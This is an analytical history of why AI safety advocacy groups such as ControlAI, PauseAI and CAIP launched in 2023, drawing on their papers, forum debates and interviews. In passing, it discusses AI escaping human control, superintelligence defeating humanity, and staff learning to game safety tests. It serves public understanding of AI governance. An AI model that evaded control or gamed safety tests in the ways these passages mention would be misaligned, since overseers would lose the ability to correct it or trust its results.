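For example, suppose a model could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting this help, it would have to hold off on deploying the model, even inside the company. If it couldn't protect the model from theft, it would also have to stop developing models with the same ability until its security improved. According to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023.

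METR hoped that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Under an RSP, development would stop if tests found danger and continue if they didn't, provided the tests were accurate. ControlAI's leaders, who wanted a moratorium, intensely disliked RSPs.

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, a paper written for ControlAI ahead of the summit, explained why. Their main objection concerned the burden of proof. Under an RSP, they wrote, a company can keep scaling until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, while the operator of a nuclear reactor has to show in advance that the reactor is safe. They raised four other objections:

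- Companies would supervise themselves, and could abandon a policy if they thought a competitor was being reckless.
- An RSP did not have to specify what a company would do after finding a dangerous ability.
- No set of tests could cover every danger.
- The safeguards that companies would need did not exist.

Some of these objections were fairer than others. METR did allow a developer to continue scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. But the developer first had to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, then tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also asked developers to say how they would respond to dangerous abilities, so the objection about missing commitments applies more to weak policies than to the kind METR recommended. The two sides were closer on testing, since METR conceded that the science was very new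 and good tests might not arrive.

They were also closer on regulation than ControlAI's campaign suggested. METR wrote that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. But it edited that paragraph on 26 October after readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute, so others shared ControlAI's concern. Later events gave some support to the doubts about voluntary promises. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, describes the original pledge as a promise to stop building AI tools if they outstripped the company's ability to control them.

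### ControlAI's dates and its window

The objection about missing safeguards is the closest any of these groups came to disillusionment with technical research at launch. Miotti and Wasil wrote that experts openly admit they don't know how to control AGI, and that Anthropic did not yet know what safeguards it would need for the most dangerous systems in its policy. But they were arguing against trusting the companies. Their plan included a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would hire scientists from around the world to learn how to control powerful AI. They evidently thought the research could succeed if the people doing it weren't in a commercial race.

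Miotti and Wasil were much more explicit about timelines than the other groups. They wrote that many experts thought extreme dangers could plausibly emerge within two to five years. They cited Bengio's testimony to the US Senate that people could lose control of AI in "as little as a few years", and reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put a 50 per cent chance on AGI by 2028. They offered no forecast of their own beyond a warning that the world "may not have many years left".

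They also claimed that world leaders had a "fleeting window of opportunity", because experts acknowledged the risk and the public supported regulation, as ControlAI's own YouGov poll of British voters had found. They said AI was powerful enough to alarm people but not yet to cause extinction, and that only a few companies could build the most advanced systems. The computers those companies needed were expensive and concentrated in a few places, which made them easier for governments to control.

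In Kingdon's theory, a policy window closes when the politics change. Miotti and Wasil had described one that could close even while politicians were still paying attention, because AI would grow more dangerous and more companies might learn to build it. ControlAI's argument therefore relied on both short timelines and public receptiveness.

Under its plan, only MAGIC could train systems using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs), a limit described as around the size of ChatGPT. The hope was that most major AI powers would sign a treaty on this within 12 months of the summit. That is extremely fast for a treaty. It would be hard to justify without short timelines, and pointless to attempt unless governments were unusually willing to act.

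Neither reason explains why ControlAI formed in October. RSPs explain the timing and the first target, since Anthropic published its policy in September and the summit was due to discuss the subject in November, but they explain less well why the founders wanted a halt. Miotti also worked at the AI company Conjecture, where his colleagues Leahy and Alfour took a very similar line. Their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), published on LessWrong on 24 October, argued that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped and that safety researchers who endorsed RSPs were hiding their real beliefs. This was awkward to say on a forum where Christiano and others who favoured RSPs were likely to reply, so it is better evidence of conviction than a paper for governments would be on its own.

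### What ControlAI says it achieved

ControlAI lists four achievements on the same web page as its founding story. It says it made AI a front-page topic in Britain, reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, and ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them. It also lists a speech in which Rishi Sunak recognised AI as a major extinction risk. These are the group's own claims, and it offers no evidence on that page that its campaign caused any of the four.

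The supposed reversal is the hardest to accept. In October, Miotti and Wasil had written only that a member of the government had briefly mentioned RSPs as a possible measure and that the summit's agenda included the topic. The government did go somewhat further, asking AI companies to publish policies in nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", according to *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*.

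The summit's discussions don't look like a reversal either. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes the first day's roundtables. The group chaired by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, credited companies with "significant progress" on safety policies, including scaling policies, but called company policies "just the baseline" and said that governments still needed to set standards and regulate. Both ControlAI and METR could welcome that conclusion. Another roundtable raised the possibility of pausing some aspects of frontier AI development, but concluded that current models posed no existential risk.

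ControlAI's account of the communiqué is better supported, at least as a description. In its paragraph on developers' responsibilities, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* mentions safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", but not scaling policies. Sunak had replied publicly to the Statement on AI Risk months before ControlAI existed.

ControlAI's later account of its founding also makes broader claims than the October 2023 paper. ControlAI now says that all the major companies admitted AGI had a 10 to 25 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. In the paper, Miotti and Wasil attributed that figure only to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was describing the chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe", which need not mean extinction. They also named only Anthropic and ARC Evals as having proposed RSPs so far, whereas ControlAI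 now says all the major companies were pushing for them. That second difference may reflect a few weeks of news, since more companies published safety policies before the summit, but the change to Amodei's figure is harder to excuse.

### A launch without any of the three reasons

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) worked on the same risks as the advocacy groups but did not campaign. In *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an undated page that mentions work planned for 2024, IAPS describes itself as a think tank that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. One team studied American regulation, another the control of computing power, and a third international governance and China.

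IAPS stressed its expertise, its independence and its refusal to take money from for-profit organisations. It wrote nothing about when AGI might arrive, what voters wanted, whether a policy window was open or how alignment research was going. It wanted to answer questions such as how an agency to regulate advanced AI should work, which researchers can start on in any year. CAIP already had an answer in a draft bill, so it had to explain why legislators should vote on it soon.

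So an AI policy group could introduce itself in 2023 without mentioning any of the three reasons, and the groups that did mention them weren't just following a convention. The researchers at IAPS may not have had longer timelines than the campaigners, because a think tank that wants officials to trust its neutrality has good reason to keep alarming forecasts off its front page. The IAPS page may also have been edited since launch, since it lists three teams and then refers to "the above four areas".

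### The launch texts side by side

Launch statements put more emphasis on public receptiveness as the year went on, and by August both AIPI and CAIP had built their plans around it. The simplest explanation is that officials had become more attentive, but the later statements also came from a different kind of group. Volunteers looking for more volunteers wrote the spring texts, while AIPI and CAIP had set out to influence Congress, and people who lobby politicians nearly always say that politicians can be persuaded.

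| Group and launch text | Short timelines | Public receptiveness | Technical disillusionment | Other main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety, post and replies (by 1 April) | Probably what prompted Samoylov, but no date | Hoped for, not claimed | Close: no early solution expected, though more research wanted | The public doesn't understand the danger |
| PauseAI, London slogans (for 19–22 May) | None | None | No: alignment unsolved but worth solving | Severity and expert worry |
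| AIPI, press release (August) | Vague urgency | Main reason, despite low salience | None | No other group measures and shapes opinion |
| CAIP, launch post (28 August) | Implied at most | Main reason for acting in 2023 | Implied at most | Governments must be able to stop unsafe AI for years |
| ControlAI, *Taking control* and later account (October) | Explicit: two to five years, citing experts | Explicit, and tied to timelines | Partial: safeguards missing, but research could succeed | Opposition to responsible scaling policies |
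| IAPS, introduction (undated, probably late 2023) | None | None | None | Policymakers need better research |

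## The longer arguments founders wrote for fellow safety advocates

The launch texts contained very little criticism of alignment research, but several founders also wrote long essays for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers there mostly accepted that AI could cause human extinction, and some of them did alignment research for a living. Founders who had given up on the research could say so there and expect readers to understand, though some readers would probably argue with them.

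### Delaying AGI for the sake of alignment

Thomas Larsen argued for slowing AI down almost ten months before he announced CAIP. On 5 November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published an essay on LessWrong arguing that many alignment researchers should stop trying to solve alignment and work on delaying AGI instead. Wasil, who later worked for both CAIP and ControlAI, also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, as Akash (2022), *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, had given feedback on it. People connected with two of the 2023 groups were therefore already discussing how to delay AGI before ChatGPT, released at the end of that month, made AI a popular subject.

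The three writers said they had changed their minds. A few months earlier, they had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem. They didn't say what had changed, but they listed their assumptions. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, thought alignment was unlikely to happen by default, and thought current approaches seemed unlikely to work.

Their main argument was that delaying AGI by a year would give every alignment researcher an extra year, not just the person who caused the delay. A commenter called Emrik calculated the break-even point for an average researcher who spends a year on delaying AGI instead of on research. If there are 300 alignment researchers, she has to delay it by only 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day. The essay's own rough estimate, which its writers were still revising, was that each hour a researcher spent on delay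 would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality.

They also thought a year of alignment research would be worth more just before AGI than earlier. If a company about to deploy a very powerful model found dangerous behaviour in a test, then stopped and warned its rivals, researchers would gain extra time at that point. There should be more of them by then, and they would know what kind of system they had to align. They might also have AI assistants, which could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022.

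The writers thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who worked on buying time would be buying it for people much better at alignment research than she was. They also expected side benefits, such as more trust between companies and more willingness to pay for safety. They believed that roughly 20 per cent of alignment researchers were working on buying time, and recommended that 40 to 60 per cent do so.

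This comes closer to technical disillusionment than anything in CAIP's launch post, and it was awkward to tell a forum full of alignment researchers. Larsen and his co-authors doubted both the current approaches and the chances that most of the people pursuing them would ever find better ones. They particularly wanted people who had tried for years without a promising idea to move to other work. But they wanted anyone with a promising approach to the core of the problem to continue, and the extra time was meant to let those people finish.

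Emrik's calculation depends on the number of researchers, so it gives the same answer whether AGI is ten years away or fifty. Timelines matter more for the alternatives, such as training better researchers.

Most of the people the essay proposed to persuade worked at AI companies. It did not discuss voters, elections or how receptive the public might be.

### Three hundred against thirty thousand

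In a comment on Akash's post, Linch found the argument for buying time intuitive but thought the numbers counted against it. He recalled an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that perhaps 30,000 people were trying to make AI more capable. Buying time would then be about 100 times less efficient on average, so a researcher would need to be 100 times better at it than at alignment for the switch to make sense. Another commenter, Max Clarke, thought only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and perhaps 3,000 were really advancing AI. That would leave the other 270 researchers to influence 3,000 people, which he considered less hopeless if they could do it.

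Emrik replied that the number of opponents cancels out of the comparison because it makes both kinds of work less likely to succeed. Linch disagreed. He wrote that if researchers found a cheap way to make AI safe, the companies would probably adopt it and might even thank them. But asking people to hold off on building AGI, he argued, goes directly against their interests and gets harder as more people have a stake in building it.

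Emrik had calculated how small a delay would be worth causing, while Linch doubted that one person could cause even that. Even a day's delay could be hard to cause, because a researcher can give a talk at an AI company without changing anyone's plans. Emrik later added that he had become substantially less optimistic about buying time, although he still thought it deserved investigation.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted in a long reply to Larsen and colleagues that the world would get much worse if more people took their advice. He wrote that a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy would quickly lose its ability to think and would be tempted to exaggerate or lie. He added that telling people how powerful AGI would be might make them want to build it. As a warning about regulation, he argued that nuclear power had not become safer when governments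 tried to control every detail of plant design. Although he objected to sending a whole community into buying time, he said it was among the best candidates for what he should do himself.

One reader then asked why campaigners shouldn't give up a little integrity to win political power, given that the world was at stake. Habryka answered that people stop trusting one another when they can see each other's reasoning going wrong. Another commenter said he would not work with anyone who had deceived a colleague to get a job done. These replies are some reason to take the founders' essays on these forums more seriously than a press release.

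Jan Kulveit was less polite. He thought the writers had reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in that field already knew. He wrote that anyone who could be talked out of technical work by such an essay was probably a poor choice for the more ambitious attempts to buy time.

### From the companies to Congress

Larsen's 2022 and 2023 plans had the same purpose but different targets. The 2022 essay proposed conferences with staff from AI companies, papers that would make the danger more concrete for machine-learning researchers, and tests that might persuade a company to delay a model. A week later, *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) listed possible projects, some of them technical. Larsen and his co-authors admitted that they had little experience with people working on AI governance and had thought even less about measures involving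 government.

A commenter called Mau noticed the gap immediately. Mau worried that people dismissed government because they knew it mainly from the news, and pointed out that the United States had a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion a year and allies in nearly every developed country. Mau also argued that competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, so even willing companies could need legislators' help. Government action might also be the only way to stop a leading company that refused to cooperate. These reasons to approach government already applied in November 2022 and didn't depend on new interest in AI from the public or Congress.

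Larsen still preferred the companies when he discussed the essay with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Wentworth asked which particular people Larsen wanted to make which particular decisions. Wentworth said that someone selling software to hospitals should find out who at each hospital makes the purchase, rather than buy general advertisements. For regulation, he likewise advised identifying the people who would write a law, the legislators whose votes would decide it and the officials who would enforce it, rather than starting a giant political movement.

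Larsen agreed this would be more efficient, but he thought talking to ordinary employees was still worthwhile. He imagined a junior employee at OpenAI who is running tests during training and sees a model rapidly becoming far more intelligent than any human. The employee stops the training and takes the results to the company's leaders, who warn DeepMind, and both companies pause. Wentworth doubted that a company of any size would behave so sensibly. He argued that if managers rewarded staff for releasing products that passed safety tests, the staff would learn to pass the tests. He also pointed out that persuading powerful people could backfire, as when Elon Musk became convinced that AI was dangerous and helped found OpenAI.

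By August 2023 Larsen had a draft bill and a legislative director, which looks much like the approach Wentworth had recommended for regulation. Wasil's experience only partly supports the obvious explanation that Congress had become willing to listen. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath, Wasil (writing as Orpheus) describes how he came to hold 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023.

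He had started working at the Center for AI Safety in March. One of his tasks was to help it answer a federal agency's request for comments on AI accountability. While working out which part of government could oversee advanced AI, he began to wonder how policymakers would react to his ideas. He consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance and found that the vast majority had never talked to congressional staff. One prominent person explicitly told him not to go.

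Wasil half expected staff to laugh off extinction as science fiction. Instead, most were busy, curious and grateful that somebody would explain what a large language model was. He had planned to hold a few meetings and continue if they went well, so this reception explains why he held so many but not why he held the first. Still, the government's request for comments had started him thinking about the details.

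The interest Wasil found was also fairly limited. About a tenth of the offices were considering legislation of their own, or at least helping with someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Many others seemed worried but were glad that somebody else was working on it. Wasil noted that congressional staff are supposed to be nice to visitors. But they often asked whether he had draft legislation, and he concluded that he should have brought some.

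We can't learn from Wasil's account what Larsen was thinking. Another possible explanation for Larsen's change of target follows from his own essay. He thought the strongest argument against buying time was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one build AGI first. A law that applied to every American developer would largely remove that problem, at least inside the United States. It would also partly answer Linch, because advocates would have to persuade Congress, which has 535 members, instead of 30,000 engineers, though the engineers' employers may well lobby against the bill.

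Wasil seems to have lost faith in the companies. In 2022 he and his co-authors were enthusiastic about tests that would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model. A year later, in *Taking control*, he and Miotti attacked responsible scaling policies, which rely on such tests.

Politicians' receptiveness probably helps explain why Larsen chose Congress and why he hurried, but he already wanted to slow AI down when hardly any of them were paying attention.

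### Holly Elmore and the case for outside pressure

Holly Elmore did not work on AI safety until it became possible to campaign for a pause. She could not have despaired of alignment research after years of doing it, though she could still believe the people who had.

In September 2023 she made the case for public advocacy to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. She first had to convince them that advocacy worked, and used the campaigns against slavery and alcohol and for women's votes as evidence. She then said that the release of ChatGPT and other recent advances had brought AI risk inside the Overton window, and cited a poll to show that the public was already worried. Her central claim was that advocates could now talk to ordinary people about extinction without being dismissed.

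Her next argument also depended on the shift in public opinion. While the public thought the danger was science fiction, safety advocates had little choice but to work inside AI companies or quietly seek influence in government, which Elmore called the "inside game". They had become good at it and had largely neglected the "outside game", meaning pressure from people the companies don't employ. The shift had made outside pressure possible, but because of the field's old habits, hardly anybody was applying it.

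Elmore knew from animal advocacy how working with companies and protesting against them could complement each other. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies and also holds protests. More radical activists may break into farms at night and film the conditions, which makes a deal with the moderates look attractive to the companies. Elmore expected something similar in AI. Organisations that test models had to worry that companies would deny them access, but with enough public anger, companies might ask to be tested.

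Timelines came up mainly as a reason to value delay. American environmental law requires government agencies to assess certain projects before they proceed, and a federal assessment takes 3.4 years on average. Elmore argued that a delay that long, which most people consider a defect, would be very welcome because some experts were talking about a catastrophe within five years. This is a version of the buying-time argument in which government officials, rather than alignment researchers, cause the delay.

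Later still, she mentioned disappointment with research, partly as a matter of morale. She reminded readers of the gloom after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of 2022 and of the "feeling of defeat on technical alignment". She said advocacy would give them something new to try and might even be fun. Her more serious criticism was that the field was leaving alignment to companies that were racing each other, although many of its members suspected there wasn't enough time for the work to succeed. She argued that a pause would give researchers more time and would protect people even if they never found a solution.

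Of her reasons, her plan therefore depended most on the public's receptiveness. If the public had still laughed at AI risk, few people would have joined her outside game. She could have made nearly the same case for a pause if alignment research had been going moderately well but was unfinished. Her readers may have affected what she emphasized, since effective altruists tend to choose causes by asking whether a problem is large, neglected and solvable, and Elmore presented advocacy in terms that would appeal to them. She also wrote that it felt wrong not to warn people.

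She worried most about politicisation. She asked readers to imagine Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI". The phrase would become useless overnight, his opponents would start to favour faster development, and politicians would discuss the subject only in slogans for their own supporters. She thought campaigners could do little to prevent this beyond building a broad coalition that was hard to identify with one party, and she expected AI to become political whether or not they took part.

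That last point is a weaker reply than it sounds, because even if AI was bound to become a party issue eventually, a campaign could make it happen sooner or put the case for safety on the losing side. Elmore's answer works better as a criticism of staying silent. She argued that if safety advocates left politics alone, AI companies and politicians would explain the issue to the public instead.

### How sure the pause campaigners were

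Greg Colbourn had no such patience for strategy. In early May 2023 he gave readers of the same forum all three reasons without softening them: AGI was basically here, alignment was nowhere near ready, and people might have only months to get AI under control. Colbourn did not found any of the groups covered here, but he thanked Samoylov for comments and recommended donating to the Campaign for AI Safety.

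Colbourn thought alignment research was inadequate because it was years behind and the timeline was short. People who were only starting out in alignment should consider campaigning for a pause, he argued, unless they were geniuses or had a significant new idea, because they didn't have time to train and then contribute. He also thought the public was becoming aware of the risk, and pointed to the open letter, Yudkowsky's article in TIME, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the British members of parliament who were calling for a summit. Some campaigners had found that people outside technology agreed with them far more readily than programmers did. He wanted more than 100 million people to join a public outcry.

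A commenter objected that Colbourn had assumed an explosive takeoff instead of arguing for it. The commenter added that hardware was improving more slowly than before, that data from phone calls might not help a model write code, and that cooperating with the companies might be another way to reduce the worst risks. Colbourn replied that the burden of proof was on those willing to gamble on systems 100 times larger. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger was months away.

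More than three years have passed without the catastrophe. Colbourn said only that people "may" have months in which to act, so this doesn't strictly refute him, but it does count against the urgency of his post. Another contributor to the forum warned at the time that if AGI was more than ten years away and nothing terrible had happened by 2028, people would remember the alarm of 2023 as an embarrassment and might stop listening just as the real danger began. A campaign that relies on short timelines can lose credibility even if it is wrong by only a few years.

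Others opposed moving the field entirely from research to campaigning. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay whose acknowledgements include Larsen, supports a major effort to restrain AI but disagrees with advocates who would effectively give up on technical progress. It argues that learning how to make AI safe is still extremely worthwhile even if alignment is difficult, especially if AI systems will do some of the alignment research.

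Joep Meindertsma made PauseAI's case to a wider audience in the summer of 2023, in a TIME article with Otto Barten, director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They also had it reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. They first wrote that the risks were "now widely recognized," citing the United Nations secretary-general and the British prime minister, but later wrote that society had barely begun to let the truth sink in. They needed both claims because leaders had to be receptive enough to make a pause worth proposing, and the public had to be capable of changing much further, since Meindertsma and Barten admitted that a pause might look unrealistic at present.

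Barten and Meindertsma wanted a pause because they thought AI might be getting close to human level, and a human-level system could do AI research, improve itself and become far more intelligent than people. They said AI companies were betting everyone's lives on solving alignment, and they doubted that the companies could make even current models reliably do what anyone wanted. Their more basic objection was that people disagree about values. A chief executive in California and a textile worker in Bangladesh might want completely different things from a superintelligence, and it wasn't clear that any existing political system could settle the matter.

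That makes the article more pessimistic about alignment than PauseAI's Brussels press release of about two months earlier, because Meindertsma now also asked whether solving the technical problem would be enough. He and Barten hadn't given up on the research, though, since they still wanted the technical problem decisively solved before anyone developed the most dangerous systems. They wanted governments to ban models likely to exceed GPT-4, starting with the United States and Britain and extending the ban by treaty.

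The founders compared superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose moves we can't predict even though we can predict that we will lose to him. One reader objected that he could beat Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, if he first removed its queen, and that an angry bear could beat him in a cage despite his doctorate. He argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory for a side that starts with less. Another reader replied that AI would have advantages of its own, since it had absorbed most of the world's written knowledge and could think far faster than people. They were debating whether AI could defeat humanity at all, which doesn't depend on public opinion or timelines. A reader who thinks it couldn't has little reason to want a pause.

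*Proposing the conditional AI safety treaty*, a later article, similarly complains that alignment has progressed much more slowly than AI. But it also notes that many people don't consider an immediate global pause politically palatable, partly because AGI may still be a long way off. By then, advocates of an immediate pause needed to establish that timelines were short before they could get agreement on one.

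By October Meindertsma was publicly much less certain. *The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023), which he co-wrote under the username joepio, listed seven questions about whether a pause would help and six about whether protesting would. The three confidently answered only one of the thirteen, saying that the risk was unacceptable if development continued as it was. That answer used the word "I", so it may have been the view of only one of them.

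It remained unclear how far away advanced AI was, how useful extra time would be for alignment, and how dangerous a "hardware overhang" would be. If a pause stops developers from training larger models but chips keep improving and accumulating, developers may make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Better training methods could have the same effect. Elmore had conceded in September that an overhang could in principle make a pause too dangerous, though she thought controlled increases in the permitted computing power might help.

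The three explained that a pause could be worth the risk of overhang if AGI was very close and alignment research only needed more time. But if researchers needed advanced AI models to study, a pause might waste the years in which they could learn the most. A campaigner who believed AGI was close could therefore still have good reason to hesitate if she thought researchers needed those models.

They were no surer about public opinion. Protests might widen the Overton window and make it easier for politicians to regulate, or they might make regulation look like the demand of a few extremists. Elmore had treated politicisation as a risk worth running, but she and her co-authors asked whether it would stop legislators from acting. They also asked how valuable it was to be the ones who founded the protest movement if somebody was going to start one anyway. Any such value would be a reason to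 launch early even if AGI wasn't close and the public wasn't on the campaigners' side.

The essay also advertised a protest on 21 October, and the writers admitted that it might not be as unbiased as they intended. The day before the protest, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* invited readers to a "rare impact opportunity" with friends and drinks afterwards, and now described protesting as "low-hanging fruit". It left out the thirteen questions about whether to come, as an invitation reasonably might, so anyone who read only the invitation would overestimate how confident the organisers had been.

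Near the end of their essay, Miller and his co-authors suggested that the purpose of the protests might be to show how severe the danger was rather than to win a pause, and that "Pause AI" might just be the clearest way to say it. In that case, the protests could succeed even if no government imposed a pause, and the organisers had less need to know when AGI would arrive or whether politicians would agree with them.

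## What founders told reporters and officials

Founders gave different reasons partly because they were talking to different people and partly because those people asked different questions. A founder writing an essay chooses what to discuss and in what order, but in an interview somebody else chooses, and may ask about something she would have left out, such as how she feels. Government committees often have their topics set by law.

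### Grief after GPT-4

Joep Meindertsma has told reporters that he first worried about AI after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He has also told them that alignment research is lagging behind progress in AI capabilities, and that humanity might soon face extinction.

Meindertsma gave a much more personal account to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, released in April 2024. They probably recorded the episode around the turn of the year, since Meindertsma described the open letter of March 2023 as about nine months old.

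When Greenberg asked how he felt about AI risk emotionally, Meindertsma said that for about seven years it had been an abstract, interesting subject. He had assumed that nothing would happen in his lifetime and that somebody else would fix the problem. After GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, he began to feel that it could happen to him and his family, perhaps soon. Around the launch of GPT-4, he cried every few days for about two months, which he compared to grief after the diagnosis of a dangerous disease. He was frustrated that people who accepted the risk did not act accordingly.

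Meindertsma probably decided to start a movement between GPT-4's launch and the Brussels protest, and those two months cover most of that period. His sense of how soon the danger might come had changed, which supports the short-timelines explanation. But he described the change as taking seriously, for the first time, something he had long half believed, rather than as revising a forecast.

He may have remembered the story as simpler than it was. In Meaker's June 2023 profile, he had been interested in AI for only a couple of years, not seven. He may have meant different kinds of interest, or Meaker may have summarised loosely. In both versions, though, the turning point was his alarm at the new models.

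Greenberg also raised the objection that dangerous AI might not be close. Meindertsma replied that researchers' estimates of when it would arrive had been falling quickly, and that a pause has to come before the danger. He said governments could wait until the median forecast date, or until the chance of dangerous AI reached 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. He thought the next training run already had a more than 1 per cent chance of producing dangerous AI, so the pause should start now.

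Meindertsma's argument depended more on how little risk he would accept than on when he expected AGI. Someone who expected AGI in 30 years could still give the next training run a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, and would agree with him if that seemed too much to risk. The 1 per cent figure was his own guess, and he offered no calculation for it.

### Time for the people doing safety research

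Near the end of the episode, Greenberg asked Meindertsma why he focused on a pause when other people worked on testing rules, on influencing the AI companies, or on technical safety. Meindertsma said that all of these were worth doing. He said that the people working on safety needed more time, and that giving it to them was his "primary reason for pausing".

This answer is unusually direct, because founders rarely rank their reasons aloud. Like the Brussels press release, it stops short of expressing technical disillusionment. It also explains why he supports the policy, not why he began campaigning. He could want a pause for the researchers' sake and still have started campaigning because GPT-4 frightened him.

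Meindertsma was less hopeful about what the researchers had to achieve. PauseAI wanted the halt to last until developers could build AI that was "provably safe", which he explained as a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. Greenberg doubted that this was possible, because an AI that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them for a hacker. Meindertsma agreed that this was a good point. He wasn't convinced that anyone could build provably safe AI and didn't know exactly how to define it. He fell back on the argument that governments can lift a pause but nobody can undo the creation of superhuman AI, which doesn't depend on the research.

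He told Greenberg that the public was more worried about AI than he had expected, but that it was a shame politicians weren't taking drastic measures seriously. In TIME the previous summer, Barten and Meindertsma had opened with the leaders who did recognise the danger. An article urging governments to act is stronger if it names some that have begun to, while a podcast has more room for complaint.

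He also said that people who heard about extinction often refused to believe it or preferred not to think about it, which he attributed to their having no way to prevent it. He offered them something to do, such as joining a protest or writing to a representative, because they might then be more willing to believe PauseAI's warning. The disarmament activists Benford studied had faced the same difficulty.

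### Joy at a poll

Holly Elmore also cried in the spring of 2023, but from happiness, when she saw polls in which most people favoured a pause. The polls were taken after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. She thought, "we're not alone", and was overjoyed that safety advocates no longer had to find a solution without everybody else's help. She recalled this as the first time she cried about the subject in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a conversation that the LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged that October. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety and had doubts about protesting.

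She told much the same story a few months later in an early 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She had known about AI safety for around ten years through the effective altruism movement, but hadn't worked on it until April 2023. She said the polls showed that the usual reason for not seeking public support no longer held. She assumed others would see this too, and when they were less keen than she had expected, she began organising protests herself.

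Elmore's account passes two of the tests for a main reason. She named what changed, and she named the same change in her September essay, the dialogue with Miles and the later interview. However, the three audiences were fairly similar, since most people in each already followed AI safety.

In the dialogue she also described an influence besides the polls. After Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME, people she had trusted to handle the situation dismissed political action with what she considered terrible arguments, and some made fun of it. They reminded her of the adults who had argued with her about eating meat when she was a vegetarian child, and who didn't need good arguments because society was on their side. Until then she had deferred to the technical people, because she knew little about machine learning and assumed she was missing something.

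She had lost confidence in alignment researchers, mainly in their political judgement, but she was gloomy about their research as well. She told Miles that she was no expert on AI but felt the field was not on track, when "we maybe only have like 5 years to solve the problem". Her training in biology had also taught her to distrust neat solutions, because a laboratory procedure can fail 60 times in the same way and then suddenly work.

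Elmore's narrower criticism in the interview was that AI companies had hired many of the people who cared about safety, and that safety work had come to mean building a more capable model and then testing it. She had already appeared on the podcast The Filan Cabinet on 12 September 2023, and Filan's episode notes list the alignment field's shift from trying to prove things to experimenting with models. Elmore thought that theoretical work might still succeed with the money and attention of a Manhattan Project. If 50 years of it produced nothing, she said, people might have to decide not to build the technology.

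Michaël, the host of The Inside View, pointed out a weakness in the argument that people's receptiveness made 2023 the time to campaign. He said campaigning was far more efficient than it would have been in 2019, because ChatGPT had made the risk easy to explain, but that by the same reasoning campaigners might do even better by waiting another two years. Some of Elmore's acquaintances had told her to wait for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to turn the public against AI without much help from campaigners.

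Elmore answered that lasting movements don't arise by themselves after an accident, because somebody has to have built the network beforehand. She also feared that no warning shot would come before the catastrophe. She rejected timing a pause for the last safe moment, which she compared to planning to brake just before a cliff whose position nobody knows.

The polls persuaded her that campaigning could work, but they gave her no reason to start in 2023 rather than 2025. She didn't need to believe that AI would probably become dangerous soon to justify starting then, only to be unable to rule it out.

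### What made a protest newsworthy

Meindertsma told Greenberg that PauseAI got its first coverage, in Politico, after he approached a journalist in Brussels. He told the journalist that the group would protest where Sam Altman was due to speak, and that it was probably the first protest in the world against AI as an existential threat. Seven people came, and the journalist talked with them about AI safety for half an hour. The resulting article's title, as Meindertsma remembered it, described a "rag-tag group" trying to pause AI, which he considered fair.

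Seven amateurs protesting against the end of the world make a better headline than half an hour of argument about alignment, but a reader would learn little from that headline about why they were there. Meindertsma's pitch also differed from the group's public explanation. PauseAI's web page said the group chose Microsoft's building because of the company's part in the race to build powerful AI. Meindertsma, by his own account, offered the journalist reasons to cover the protest, stressing its novelty and a famous speaker, which explained almost nothing about why anyone would hold it.

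Meindertsma said that journalists covered the first protests well but later ones hardly at all, and that PauseAI had put more effort into recruiting as a result. News reports are therefore a better record of what campaigners said in the spring and summer of 2023 than of how their reasons developed afterwards.

Elmore had a similar experience in San Francisco. On 29 September 2023 she led about 25 people in a protest outside Meta's building against the company's release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the company can't take it back. More reporters contacted Elmore than she could easily handle. She suspected that many already had something to say about Meta and wanted her opinion on other ways the company had annoyed people. Her next protest, held in a park as one of seven around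 the world aimed at the British summit, got less attention.

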